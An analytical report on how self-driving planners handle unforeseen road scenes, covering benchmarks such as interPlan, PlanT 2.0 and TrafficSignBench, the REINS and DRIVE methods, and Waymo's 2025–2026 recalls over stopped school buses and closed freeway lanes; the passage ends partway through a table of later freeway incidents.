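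They therefore built a benchmark, interPlan, by altering nuPlan recordings. It has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight kinds: roadworks, an accident, jaywalking pedestrians, a parked vehicle to steer around, a parked vehicle to overtake through the oncoming lane, and required lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving.

The score is nuPlan's closed-loop score with a few changes. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. In the accident and overtaking scenes, the testers switched off the penalty for driving against traffic, because the car has to use the oncoming lane. NAVSIM bases such exceptions on what the human driver did, but nobody had driven through these scenes, so the testers had to choose the exceptions themselves.

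| Planner | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | interPlan | Obstacles and pedestrians only | Lane changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 30 | 62 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 13 | 61 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 37 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 23 | 28 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| PDM-Closed guided by a language model | – | 53 | 43 | 70 |

The last two columns, which average the results by kind of scene, weaken Hallgarten and colleagues' conclusion that the rule-based planners did better than the learned ones. In the lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed and IDM never reached the target lane, but they scored about 60 because they drove safely in their own lane. In the other scenes, IDM scored lower than two of the learned planners.

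The accident scenes contain crashed vehicles in contact with each other, which are rare or absent in real datasets, and a planner has to predict that these vehicles will not move off again. PDM-Closed stopped behind them and scored 0, as did every other planner in the original comparison except DTPP, which changed lanes in time in some scenes.

Some successes were also accidental. PDM-Open, which receives no information about other vehicles, got past a parked car in the easiest overtaking scene because it failed to follow a curve in its lane. In scenes with pedestrians, PDM-Closed did worse than the simpler IDM, partly because it looks only two seconds ahead. In two of these scenes, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon.

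The best score, 53, came from a hybrid of the small language model Llama-7B and PDM-Closed. Once a second, the language model chose whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake an obstacle, or stop and wait, and PDM-Closed worked out the trajectory. With GPT-3.5 in place of Llama-7B, the hybrid scored 40, less than PDM-Closed alone. The hybrid sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck. These language models are now very old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

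Later planners have done much better. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that can change lanes and relax its rules, and that nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score. Combined with a language-based planner, it reached 74. Among learned planners, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 38.35 for its own method and 24.71 for Diffusion Planner. But the eight kinds of scene were public by then, and handling them requires changing lanes and relaxing rules. The higher scores are good evidence that engineers can close a gap once a test has revealed it, but much weaker evidence of how planners would handle new kinds of scene that nobody has published.

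### Moving one obstacle

InterPlan reveals failures, but each scene differs from ordinary driving in several ways, so their causes are hard to identify. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) changed one thing at a time in *PlanT 2.0*. Their planner receives a list of objects with positions and sizes instead of camera images, so a researcher can move one object without changing anything else.

PlanT 2.0 learned to drive in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by imitating recordings of a rule-based expert program called PDM-Lite rather than recordings of people. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite, so its failures are not explained by weak planning in general.

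In one experiment, researchers moved the car closer to roadworks that blocked its lane. The planner steered around them from a moderate distance, but from two shorter distances its lane change was no steeper, so the planned path ran into the roadworks. The expert had always changed lanes in the same way, and few training scenes involved a lane change, so the planner had mostly memorised the expert's trajectories. A collision check like SafetyNet's could reject such a path, but the car would still need a better one.

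Other changes exposed similar shortcuts:

| Change to the scene | Planner's response | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or the roadside | Swerves as if they were still in its lane | Roadworks varied too little in training |
| Cones removed but the warning sign left in the lane | Drives at the sign | It had learned to react to the cones |
| Car turned 10 to 15 degrees while traffic approaches | Plans to drive on at normal speed | The expert turned out only when the road was clear |
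| Car placed within 6 metres of a parked car that is about to pull out | Plans to drive at 36 km/h | Training contained no such late cut-in |

The third shortcut is especially dangerous because the planner uses the car's own angle as evidence that the road is clear. Once the car has begun to pull out, the planner no longer reassesses whether it should. Recordings of human drivers might fix the first fault, because people change lanes at many distances and angles, but might not fix the third, because people also tend to pull out only when they think the road is clear.

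Most of these tests used a single scene, and the rotation test used four. The tests show that the faults exist, but not how often they would cause a crash. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain the planner on more varied driving to confirm their explanations, and they acknowledge that some faults may be specific to CARLA or to PDM-Lite.

They also tested the planner in an unfamiliar town by leaving that town out of the training data. Its score on long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. But the town had supplied almost 40% of the data, and they replaced its examples with repeats of others, so some of the drop probably comes from less varied training.

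### Obeying signs on new roads

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests in closed loop whether planners obey traffic signs. It has automatic checks for 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, grouped into 29 types of scenario, and places the signs on real road layouts from Moscow.

The scenarios cover priority, speed, obstacles and routing. The obstacle group includes detours, blocked roads and bus lanes. The routing group includes no-entry signs and forbidden turns. The forbidden road is deliberately the shorter way to the destination, so a planner that ignores the sign will tend to break the rule.

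The main measure is Sign Compliance × Destination (SCD), the share of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The overall score gives each type of scenario equal weight:

```
SCD = (1/29) · Σₖ ( successful runs of type k / all runs of type k )
```

The measure also requires the car to reach its destination, because a car that crashes before a forbidden turn has not shown that it would have obeyed the sign. Each type has 200 test runs, with ten variations of traffic and starting conditions on each of 20 maps.

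| Planner | Reached the destination | SCD, obstacles | SCD, routing | SCD, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| CaRL, trained by reward | 73.7% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 56.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT 2.0, trained further on the signs | 74.8% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| IDM with the sign rules imposed | 79.2% | 88.3% | 59.7% | 76.9% |
| CaRL with the sign rules imposed | 81.3% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

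The eight standard planners, five of them versions of IDM, scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. None of them had explicit access to the sign rules, and IDM only follows its lane and the car ahead, so it could hardly choose the longer, lawful route. The low scores are better evidence about existing benchmarks, which let planners score well without knowing these rules, than about the planners.

For the further training, the researchers imposed the sign rules on the eight standard planners and kept the best drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination. PlanT 2.0 learned from 29,462 of these drives and also received the identity of each sign as an input.

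In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but did not finish the route. This happened in 1,430 of the 5,800 runs (24.7%), while it broke the rule in only 198 (3.4%). With one routing sign, it never broke the rule but succeeded in only 36% of runs. It collided in 37.5% of the runs with that sign and left the road in 28.5%. Violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, which accounted for 36.4% of them. It complied about 81% of the time in these two cases.

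The 96.6% compliance rate is therefore generous, since it can include cars that crashed before the sign was fully tested. In a comparison on 580 of the runs, compliance was 90.3%, a larger difference than chance would explain.

To test whether the planner was using the signs, the researchers left each sign standing but removed the information about which sign it was. The success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4% overall and from 83.8% to 5.6% in the obstacle scenarios. This is strong evidence that the planner had learned to act on the signs and had not just improved at driving in general.

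### Signs that are missing from the training data

All 29 types of scenario appear in both the training and the test data, and only the maps in the test data are new. The 72.3% result therefore shows that a planner can learn a rule from examples and apply it on another road, but not how it would respond to a type of sign missing from the training data.

The closest evidence on new signs is the test with the sign identities removed. The planner has a separate learned input for each class of sign, so a new sign would have no learned meaning, much like the anonymous ones. The 15.4% success rate in that test suggests the planner would usually fail on new signs. A direct test would leave several signs out of training and then test the planner on them. It could also show whether a planner that has learned "no left turn" needs any examples of "no right turn".

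Imposing the written rules on IDM raised its score from 7.2% to 76.9%, slightly above the planner that had learned from examples. But the rules have the same limit, because someone must notice that a rule is missing before adding it to the existing 29.

Smirnova and colleagues also compared their list with other countries' traffic codes. In both Germany and China, 91% of the 34 signs have an equivalent. The comparison helps anyone adapting the benchmark, but it leaves out German and Chinese signs that are missing from the Russian list. The tests also give the planner the signs directly instead of making it recognise them. They usually involve one target rule at a time, so they leave out conflicts such as a mandatory turn into a road blocked by an accident.

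### Writing a rule when none fits

A planner could, in principle, generate the missing rule itself. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores executable rules and uses a language model to generate a new one when none fits well. A typical stored rule is to slow down if the time to collision is below 3.5 seconds and the vehicle ahead is less than 40 metres away.

The language model chooses the rule's conditions and action, and the software sets the thresholds from recent driving data. A learned traffic model then predicts the next five steps, which cover one second. If the rule passes a check on that prediction, the software stores the rule for later use.

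The published formula for this check accepts a rule only if the conditions that trigger it stay true at every predicted step. It would therefore wrongly reject a rule such as "brake if the time to collision is below two seconds" when braking restores a safe gap, and accept it when braking doesn't. The software may differ from the formula, and a separate check simulates the possible actions each time the planner chooses one.

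REINS was tested in a simple simulator and on recorded traffic, including the highD motorway recordings. The table gives the share of 20-second runs with at least one collision.

| Planner | Use of rules | Simulated motorway | Simulated intersection | highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Language guidance from driver handbooks | 35.51% | 42.22% | 32.87% |
| PDDL | Fixed executable rules | 25.93% | 32.12% | 23.12% |
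| Plan-R1 | Rules used as rewards in training | 12.83% | 20.37% | 12.78% |
| MPC | No explicit traffic rules | 14.27% | 25.38% | 18.34% |
| REINS without new rules | Fixed executable rules | 9.63% | 13.95% | 9.95% |
| REINS with new rules | Executable rules added while driving | 5.67% | 9.08% | 6.12% |

Fixed executable rules beat guidance in ordinary language, which fits the argument that a planner needs rules it can check. But executable rules cannot fully explain the results, because MPC, a classical planner that optimises the next few steps and has no explicit traffic rules, had fewer collisions than PDDL. When Cui and colleagues gave PDDL the same variables and threshold-setting method as REINS, its collision rate on the simulated motorway fell only from 25.93% to 21.37%.

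The last two rows are the fairest test of writing rules on the fly, because they compare the same system with and without the new rules. On the simulated motorway, 57 new rules reduced the collision rate by about four percentage points. This is a substantial gain, but REINS already had most of its advantage over the language-guided planner without the new rules. The traffic was deliberately difficult, and Cui and colleagues do not claim these rates are good enough for a real vehicle.

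They also report that REINS complied with its own rules at more than 98% of time steps. This figure does not measure compliance with traffic law.

Delay is a larger barrier to using the method on the road. Obtaining and checking a rule takes 1.59 seconds on average. The simulator paused while this happened, but a real car at 90 km/h would travel about 40 metres. Cui and colleagues propose that the car carry out a cautious fallback action while the language model works, and use the new rule the next time it meets a similar scene. The new rule could therefore help only in situations that recur.

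### What counts as a novel scene for REINS

The test scenes were motorways, merges, roundabouts and intersections with other vehicles. The software called the language model when no stored rule fitted well enough, which happened in 70% of cases in the first 250 runs on the simulated motorway and in 12.81% in the last 250 of 1,000 runs. A "novel" scene here is therefore mostly an unfamiliar combination of speeds and gaps in ordinary traffic.

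New rules can combine only 44 predefined variables, such as speed, distance and road friction, and can recommend only five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. None of the variables represents a traffic cone, a police officer or standing water. The language model may be able to interpret a police officer's signal, but it cannot put that interpretation into a rule the planner can use.

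The rules did not transfer well even between sets of ordinary traffic. When Cui and colleagues built the initial store of rules from German recordings and moved it to the simulated motorway, the collision rate after 1,000 runs was 11.20% without new rules and 6.21% with them. They acknowledge that few of the old rules could be reused without further learning.

*C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with *REINS*, presents its planner as a way to handle previously unseen environments. It tests the planner on the same four simulated road types and the same two collections of recordings.

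### Constraints learned from one intersection dataset

Another approach is to learn the rules from recorded driving and then check whether they hold elsewhere. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, trained a model on drone recordings of an urban intersection. For each small step from one state s to the next, s′, it learns a cost φ that is low if human drivers often move that way:

```
p(s′ | s) ∝ exp( −φ(s, s′) )
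```

A step breaks the learned constraint if its cost is above 0.05. The planner must satisfy this constraint and handwritten limits on speed, acceleration and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers then tested the planner, without retraining, on recordings of roundabouts and motorways.

| Share of steps that break the constraint | Roundabouts | Motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | 0.00% | 0.00% |
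| Handwritten collision constraint | 4.70% | 4.58% |
| Handwritten speed constraint | 3.34% | 3.62% |

A constraint too lenient to rule anything out would also produce the zero violation rates that Geng and colleagues take as evidence that the learned constraint transfers between road types. On the original intersection recording, all four planning methods in the comparison also broke the learned constraint 0.00% of the time. On a second recording from the same dataset, one method broke the speed constraint in 32.22% of steps and the learned constraint in none.

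The handwritten collision constraint is more informative than the learned one, which showed no change on unfamiliar roads. The handwritten constraint requires a gap of 10 metres to the vehicle ahead, so a breach is not necessarily a crash. The four methods broke it in at most 1.37% of steps on the first intersection recording and in 3.28% to 3.83% on the second. The rate was more than 4.5% on roundabouts and motorways, which suggests that the planner got somewhat worse on unfamiliar roads.

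These road types were new to the model, but they contained normal traffic and no unusual obstacles. The motorway test may not have involved normal motorway driving, because the only speed limit the researchers list is 13.9 m/s (about 50 km/h).

### Situations nobody thought to simulate

A single simulated crash shows that a planner has a fault, provided the simulator is realistic in the relevant respects. Successful runs are harder to interpret. If a planner passed 5,800 independent runs without a failure, one could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,900 runs of the same kind. That estimate would not cover kinds of scenes the simulator never produces, however many more runs the planner passed.

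The simulated drivers can also affect the result. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple reacting traffic with a more realistic version and found that rule-based planners no longer had an advantage, while learned planners improved. InterPlan's simulated drivers also follow simple formulas, so its ranking of planners might change in the same way.

Software can search for failures caused by combinations of movements that no engineer would have listed. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, train some of the simulated drivers to cause trouble for the planner, alone or in pairs, and then train the planner to cope with them. But the hostile drivers use the same set of movements as the normal ones, so the search can produce two cars boxing in a third but not a flooded underpass.

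Researchers can better approximate unforeseen situations by having one team build a planner while another, working separately, chooses signs and obstacles that the first team has never seen. The results would show how the planner handles things its makers overlooked, which is more informative than another test on familiar categories. The test would still cover only what the second team had thought of. A real construction zone, such as those Waymo's vehicles met on freeways in 2026, can combine cones, lane markings and workers in ways that neither team had imagined.

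A simulator can also test a general fallback that does not depend on recognising the situation. Testers could put objects of arbitrary shape in the road and check that the vehicle always stops before reaching them. They would still have to decide where stopping is safe. Stopping for an unknown object is probably right on a quiet street but is wrong on a railway crossing, and testers will find this failure only if the simulator includes a railway crossing.

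## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

The law on stopped school buses leaves little room for interpretation. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, for example, requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus with its stop signals on to stop and remain stopped. Waymo's engineers had accounted for this, and its robotaxis slowed down or stopped for buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

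The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove down its entire left side. On the way it passed students who were getting off, the arm that keeps children from walking close to the front bumper, and the extended stop arm.

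NHTSA had a report of only one incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had very likely been others.

### How the cars came to drive on

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains the fault. Waymo had designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, an encounter with a school bus could go like this:

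1. The car slows or stops for a bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car yields, the software predicts what the bus and other vehicles intend to do.
3. The software concludes that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It decides that the car should move out of the way.
5. The car drives past the bus before the lights go off or the arm folds back.

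The report does not describe the new predictions. The software may have expected the bus to pull away soon, in which case a car standing near the bus's path would seem to be blocking it, even though a bus that is loading children is not waiting for the car to move.

The features for priority vehicles were older than the August release, but Waymo says this behaviour first appeared in that release. A ranked list of rules, like those for overtaking a cyclist, can show how that is possible, though Waymo has not said its software works this way. The table scores two invented rules, with 1 for a breach.

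| Software's conclusion | Option | Impedes a priority vehicle | Passes a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus is not held up | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| | Drive on | 0 | 1 |
| The bus is held up | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| | Drive on | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rule against impeding ranks first. As long as the software predicts that the car isn't holding up the bus, staying and passing tie on that rule, and the car stays. If the software predicts that the car is holding up the bus, the same ranking sends the car past it. Engineers could therefore have the rules in the wrong order for years without seeing any harm, and then expose the mistake by changing the predictions.

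Waymo's fix is consistent with this explanation. Waymo says its updated software no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. If the two rules in the table swap places, the car stays stopped in both cases, even when the software wrongly concludes that the bus is held up. The report does not say whether Waymo also corrected the predictions.

The law already covered this situation, the software already had a response to it, and trying not to block a bus is reasonable. The fault came from a combination of parts, so it was hard to find by testing each part separately. A new prediction method could be more accurate on average and still give a worse result at a bus stop. Replaying recorded bus stops with the complete new release might have revealed the problem, but the report does not describe the tests that Waymo ran before the release.

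### The fix and the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates its cars in stages |
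| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

In the United States, a manufacturer can recall a vehicle for a software defect without anyone taking it to a garage. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had updated them all before it filed, so the recall mainly documented the defect and remedy.

The first event may be the one in Atlanta. Waymo gives the same date but no location, and it writes that the car slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes a car that stopped. Waymo found the event it describes through its own monitoring, and no citation followed.

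Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 violations in Austin alone since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the videos of these violations date from 19 August to 14 November.

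Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven of the district's violations are not among them. Some of these may have happened before most cars received the August release, and others may have had a different cause. The recall may therefore have addressed only part of the problem from the start.

According to the district's letter, five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working, but this was premature because all five violations happened during the rollout, and the cars involved may not have received the new software yet.

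Later incidents are harder to explain this way. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a complaint about a video from 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. The video shows a Waymo car passing a bus that was loading students and had flashed its red lights for nearly a minute. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

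The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would suspend driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension.

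### A remote assistant's "No"

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining the incident and gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

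Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle overtook it on the right and passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

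In effect, the assistant told the car whether the rule's condition was met. The rule "stay stopped for a school bus with active signals" gives the wrong result if someone mistakenly reports that the signals are off. At least as Waymo describes it, the November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed what the car does when it recognises that it should stay stopped.

The NTSB does not explain the assistant's answer. The images may have been poor, the assistant may have misread them, or the question may have been unclear. The NTSB also does not say how confident the software was that the signals were on, or whether the software could have overruled the assistant. Waymo could require the assistant's answer to match the car's own camera data before the car moves, but then a car that mistook an ordinary parked bus for a loading school bus might stay there indefinitely, which is the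 kind of problem that asking a person is supposed to resolve.

Recognising school bus signals seems to have been a wider concern. The Verge reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the Austin school district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions. Such data would help a car tell whether a bus's signals are on, but would not be needed to correct the order of the car's priorities.

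### Five other drivers

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. If one of those five had been recording for a driving dataset, a planner that drove past the bus could have scored better than one that stayed stopped, both on displacement error and on a filtered score like NAVSIM's. The same can happen when a recorded driver runs a red light.

The five drivers are not a fair sample of Austin's motorists. The NTSB picked this stop because a Waymo car had passed the bus, and its account gives no count of the drivers who stopped and waited. But illegally passing a stopped school bus is common. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

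A car stopped for a school bus needs to allow for another driver overtaking it, as happened here, but other drivers' habits do not justify passing the bus. The law requires drivers to stop because children cross near the bus, sometimes from behind it where an approaching driver cannot see them, and frequent violations do not reduce that danger. Passing traffic can also mislead another driver or a remote assistant into thinking the road is open, and a program trained on recordings can make the same error.

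Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, using human behaviour as a benchmark. Each of the 24 violations in Austin was a failure by the legal standard, but a fleet could break the law regularly and still do well compared with human drivers. Nothing in the filings indicates that Waymo's cars passed buses because they had copied human drivers.

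### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has publicly defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Peña says that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In a January 2026 statement quoted by Education Week (2026), he said that Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and that the company was confident its safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

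The pedestrian figure deserves some weight because injuries matter more than citations, and Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, far more than most planners cover in tests. If robotaxis do injure so many fewer pedestrians, taking them off the road for about eight hours every school day, as the district wanted, could put more people at risk, depending on how passengers travelled instead.

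But the figure covers pedestrians of all ages on every kind of road in Waymo's service areas. Encounters with loading school buses are a tiny part of that driving, so the cars could be much worse than human drivers at school bus stops without visibly changing the total. Waymo also made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it compares its cars with.

The absence of collisions is even weaker evidence. If 24 illegal passes end without a collision, the true risk could be as high as about 12% per pass, at the 95% confidence level. Most illegal passes by human drivers also end without a collision. Waymo's recall report also states that the car's sensors remained fully functional during the pass. Working sensors would help with a child already in view, but cameras and laser scanners cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus who is about to step out.

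To support the claim, Waymo would need to show how often its cars and human drivers pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one. The figure of "thousands" of encounters a week is too vague to give that rate, and it may include moving buses. A count of human violations in Austin doesn't give a rate either, because nobody has published how many drivers met a stopped bus and waited. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer would supply Waymo's half of the comparison.

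In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects the defence altogether, objecting that Waymo chose to keep exposing children to an avoidable danger after at least two failed attempts to fix it. This objection is strong even if Waymo does better on average than human drivers, because one company controls the software in every Waymo car and knew about the fault, whereas a city cannot correct thousands of motorists at once. Waymo could also have done something short of a full suspension, such as routing cars away from bus stops at pick-up times, though that might not have been easy with buses moving through the whole city.

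### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the recall remedy. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

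Violations continued after the November update, but the update may have made them less frequent. Most cars ran the faulty release for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 50, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. The real numbers are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

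Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If the Austin buses were still using their cameras, this suggests progress. The district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025, which would amount to around 30 in 20 weeks of school. But a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as in the first event in Waymo's recall report, and most schools close for much of the summer.

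The query could lead NHTSA to seek another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA has not yet announced a result. The newer recalls reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) concern closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, not school buses.

### Written rules or learned behaviour?

The filings do not show which parts of Waymo's system followed written rules and which had learned their behaviour from data. In the recall report, Waymo left the section headed "Description of the cause" blank. The report describes "features" that avoid impeding priority vehicles and a remedy that changes what the software prioritises. This wording suggests rules that an engineer can reorder, but it could also describe a trained network. The changed prediction method was probably a learned component, as such methods usually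 are.

How far anyone can trust the remedy depends on whether engineers wrote the two priorities as rules or a network learned to balance them. If they were rules, engineers could swap them and check that staying stopped always ranks higher when the software recognises an active school bus. Any later violation would then point to an error elsewhere, such as a misread signal or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. If a network had learned the balance, Waymo would have had to retrain it or add a separate check. Retraining alone could make violations rarer without ruling them out, and testers would need many more encounters with stopped school buses to measure the improvement.

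In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing information. It asked under what criteria the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus, whether those criteria vary by location, and whether Waymo believes its approach complies with every applicable law. For each incident, it requested an explanation of the decision and video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. Those recordings could show an investigator whether the software had wrongly predicted that the bus was about to leave, had failed to recognise the signals, or had recognised them and driven on anyway.

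## Waymo at closed freeway lanes, floods and police signals in 2026

In 2026, Waymo filed further recalls because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, driven onto a flooded road and failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. A car can make such a mistake because it does not recognise the scene, has no suitable response, or has one but prioritises something else. Engineers need to know which of these happened, since a better detector will not help a car that already detects the lane closure.

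### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo describes the first freeway failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that the manufacturer fills in. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures.

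On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that were driving beside a closed freeway lane passed between the cones and entered lanes under construction. The April measures may have worked for planned ramp closures but not for a row of cones next to an open lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, and the 13 are not independent failures. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake in reading a closure, whereas the next human driver may well read it correctly. Waymo also had a chance to divert the later cars once the first had gone wrong, although the report does not give the times between entries.

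### Recognition or priorities?

Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. Its account is specific, and nothing else on record contradicts it. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

An example with ranked rules shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a lorry merges too close to a car, and the car can either stay where it is or move into the coned-off lane. The table scores each option against two invented rules, where 1 means a breach.

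| Software's conclusion | Option | Too close to a hazard | In a closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next lane is open | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| | Move over | 0 | 0 |
| The next lane is closed | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| | Move over | 0 | 1 |

If the software classifies the closed lane as open, it detects no conflict between the two rules, and the car moves over whichever rule ranks first. If the software classifies the lane as closed, the car moves over only if avoiding the hazard ranks above staying out of closed lanes. A video shot from outside could not distinguish the two cases, because the car takes the same path in both. Swapping the two rules would prevent the entry only in the second case.

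Waymo does not say what the "other hazards" were. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). The hazard could therefore have been merging traffic, but a passenger cannot tell whether the software had recognised the cones.

The kinds of check that many planners use can also miss a lane closure marked by cones. A collision check that treats each cone as a separate object will pass a path that fits between two of them. A drivable-surface check will pass it too if it relies on a map that shows the lane as open. The closure depends on people reading a row of cones as a line. In simulation, PlanT 2.0 relied on cones so heavily that it drove at a roadworks sign when researchers removed them. The filing does not show whether Waymo's software has either weakness.

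### The June remedy

In the first version of NHTSA's report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The 2 July version lists the changes the company had made.

| Change | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Scene not recognised |
| "More appropriate" priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Wrong priority |
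| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Missing or weak response |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | Missing or weak response |
| Better identification of planned closures, to prevent entry | Scene not recognised |
| More help from remote assistants after a car has entered | Missing or weak response |

Waymo worked on every possible cause at once, so its list of repairs does not show which fault led the seven cars to drive between the cones. This approach was sensible if its engineers had found several faults or could not separate them.

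The lower speed is useful because it does not depend on the other changes working. The car slows down when it may be in a construction zone, before the software has identified one for certain. But a false alarm makes the car slow down on an open freeway, where the driver behind does not expect it. Waymo has not published how likely a construction zone must be before the car slows down.

Waymo began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo does not say whether it kept the last few cars off freeways until they had the new software. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, was still reporting the return as a new development on 29 July, so it was probably gradual.

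### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars soon entered closed lanes again. According to Rivers, the company's second freeway recall (26E086) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
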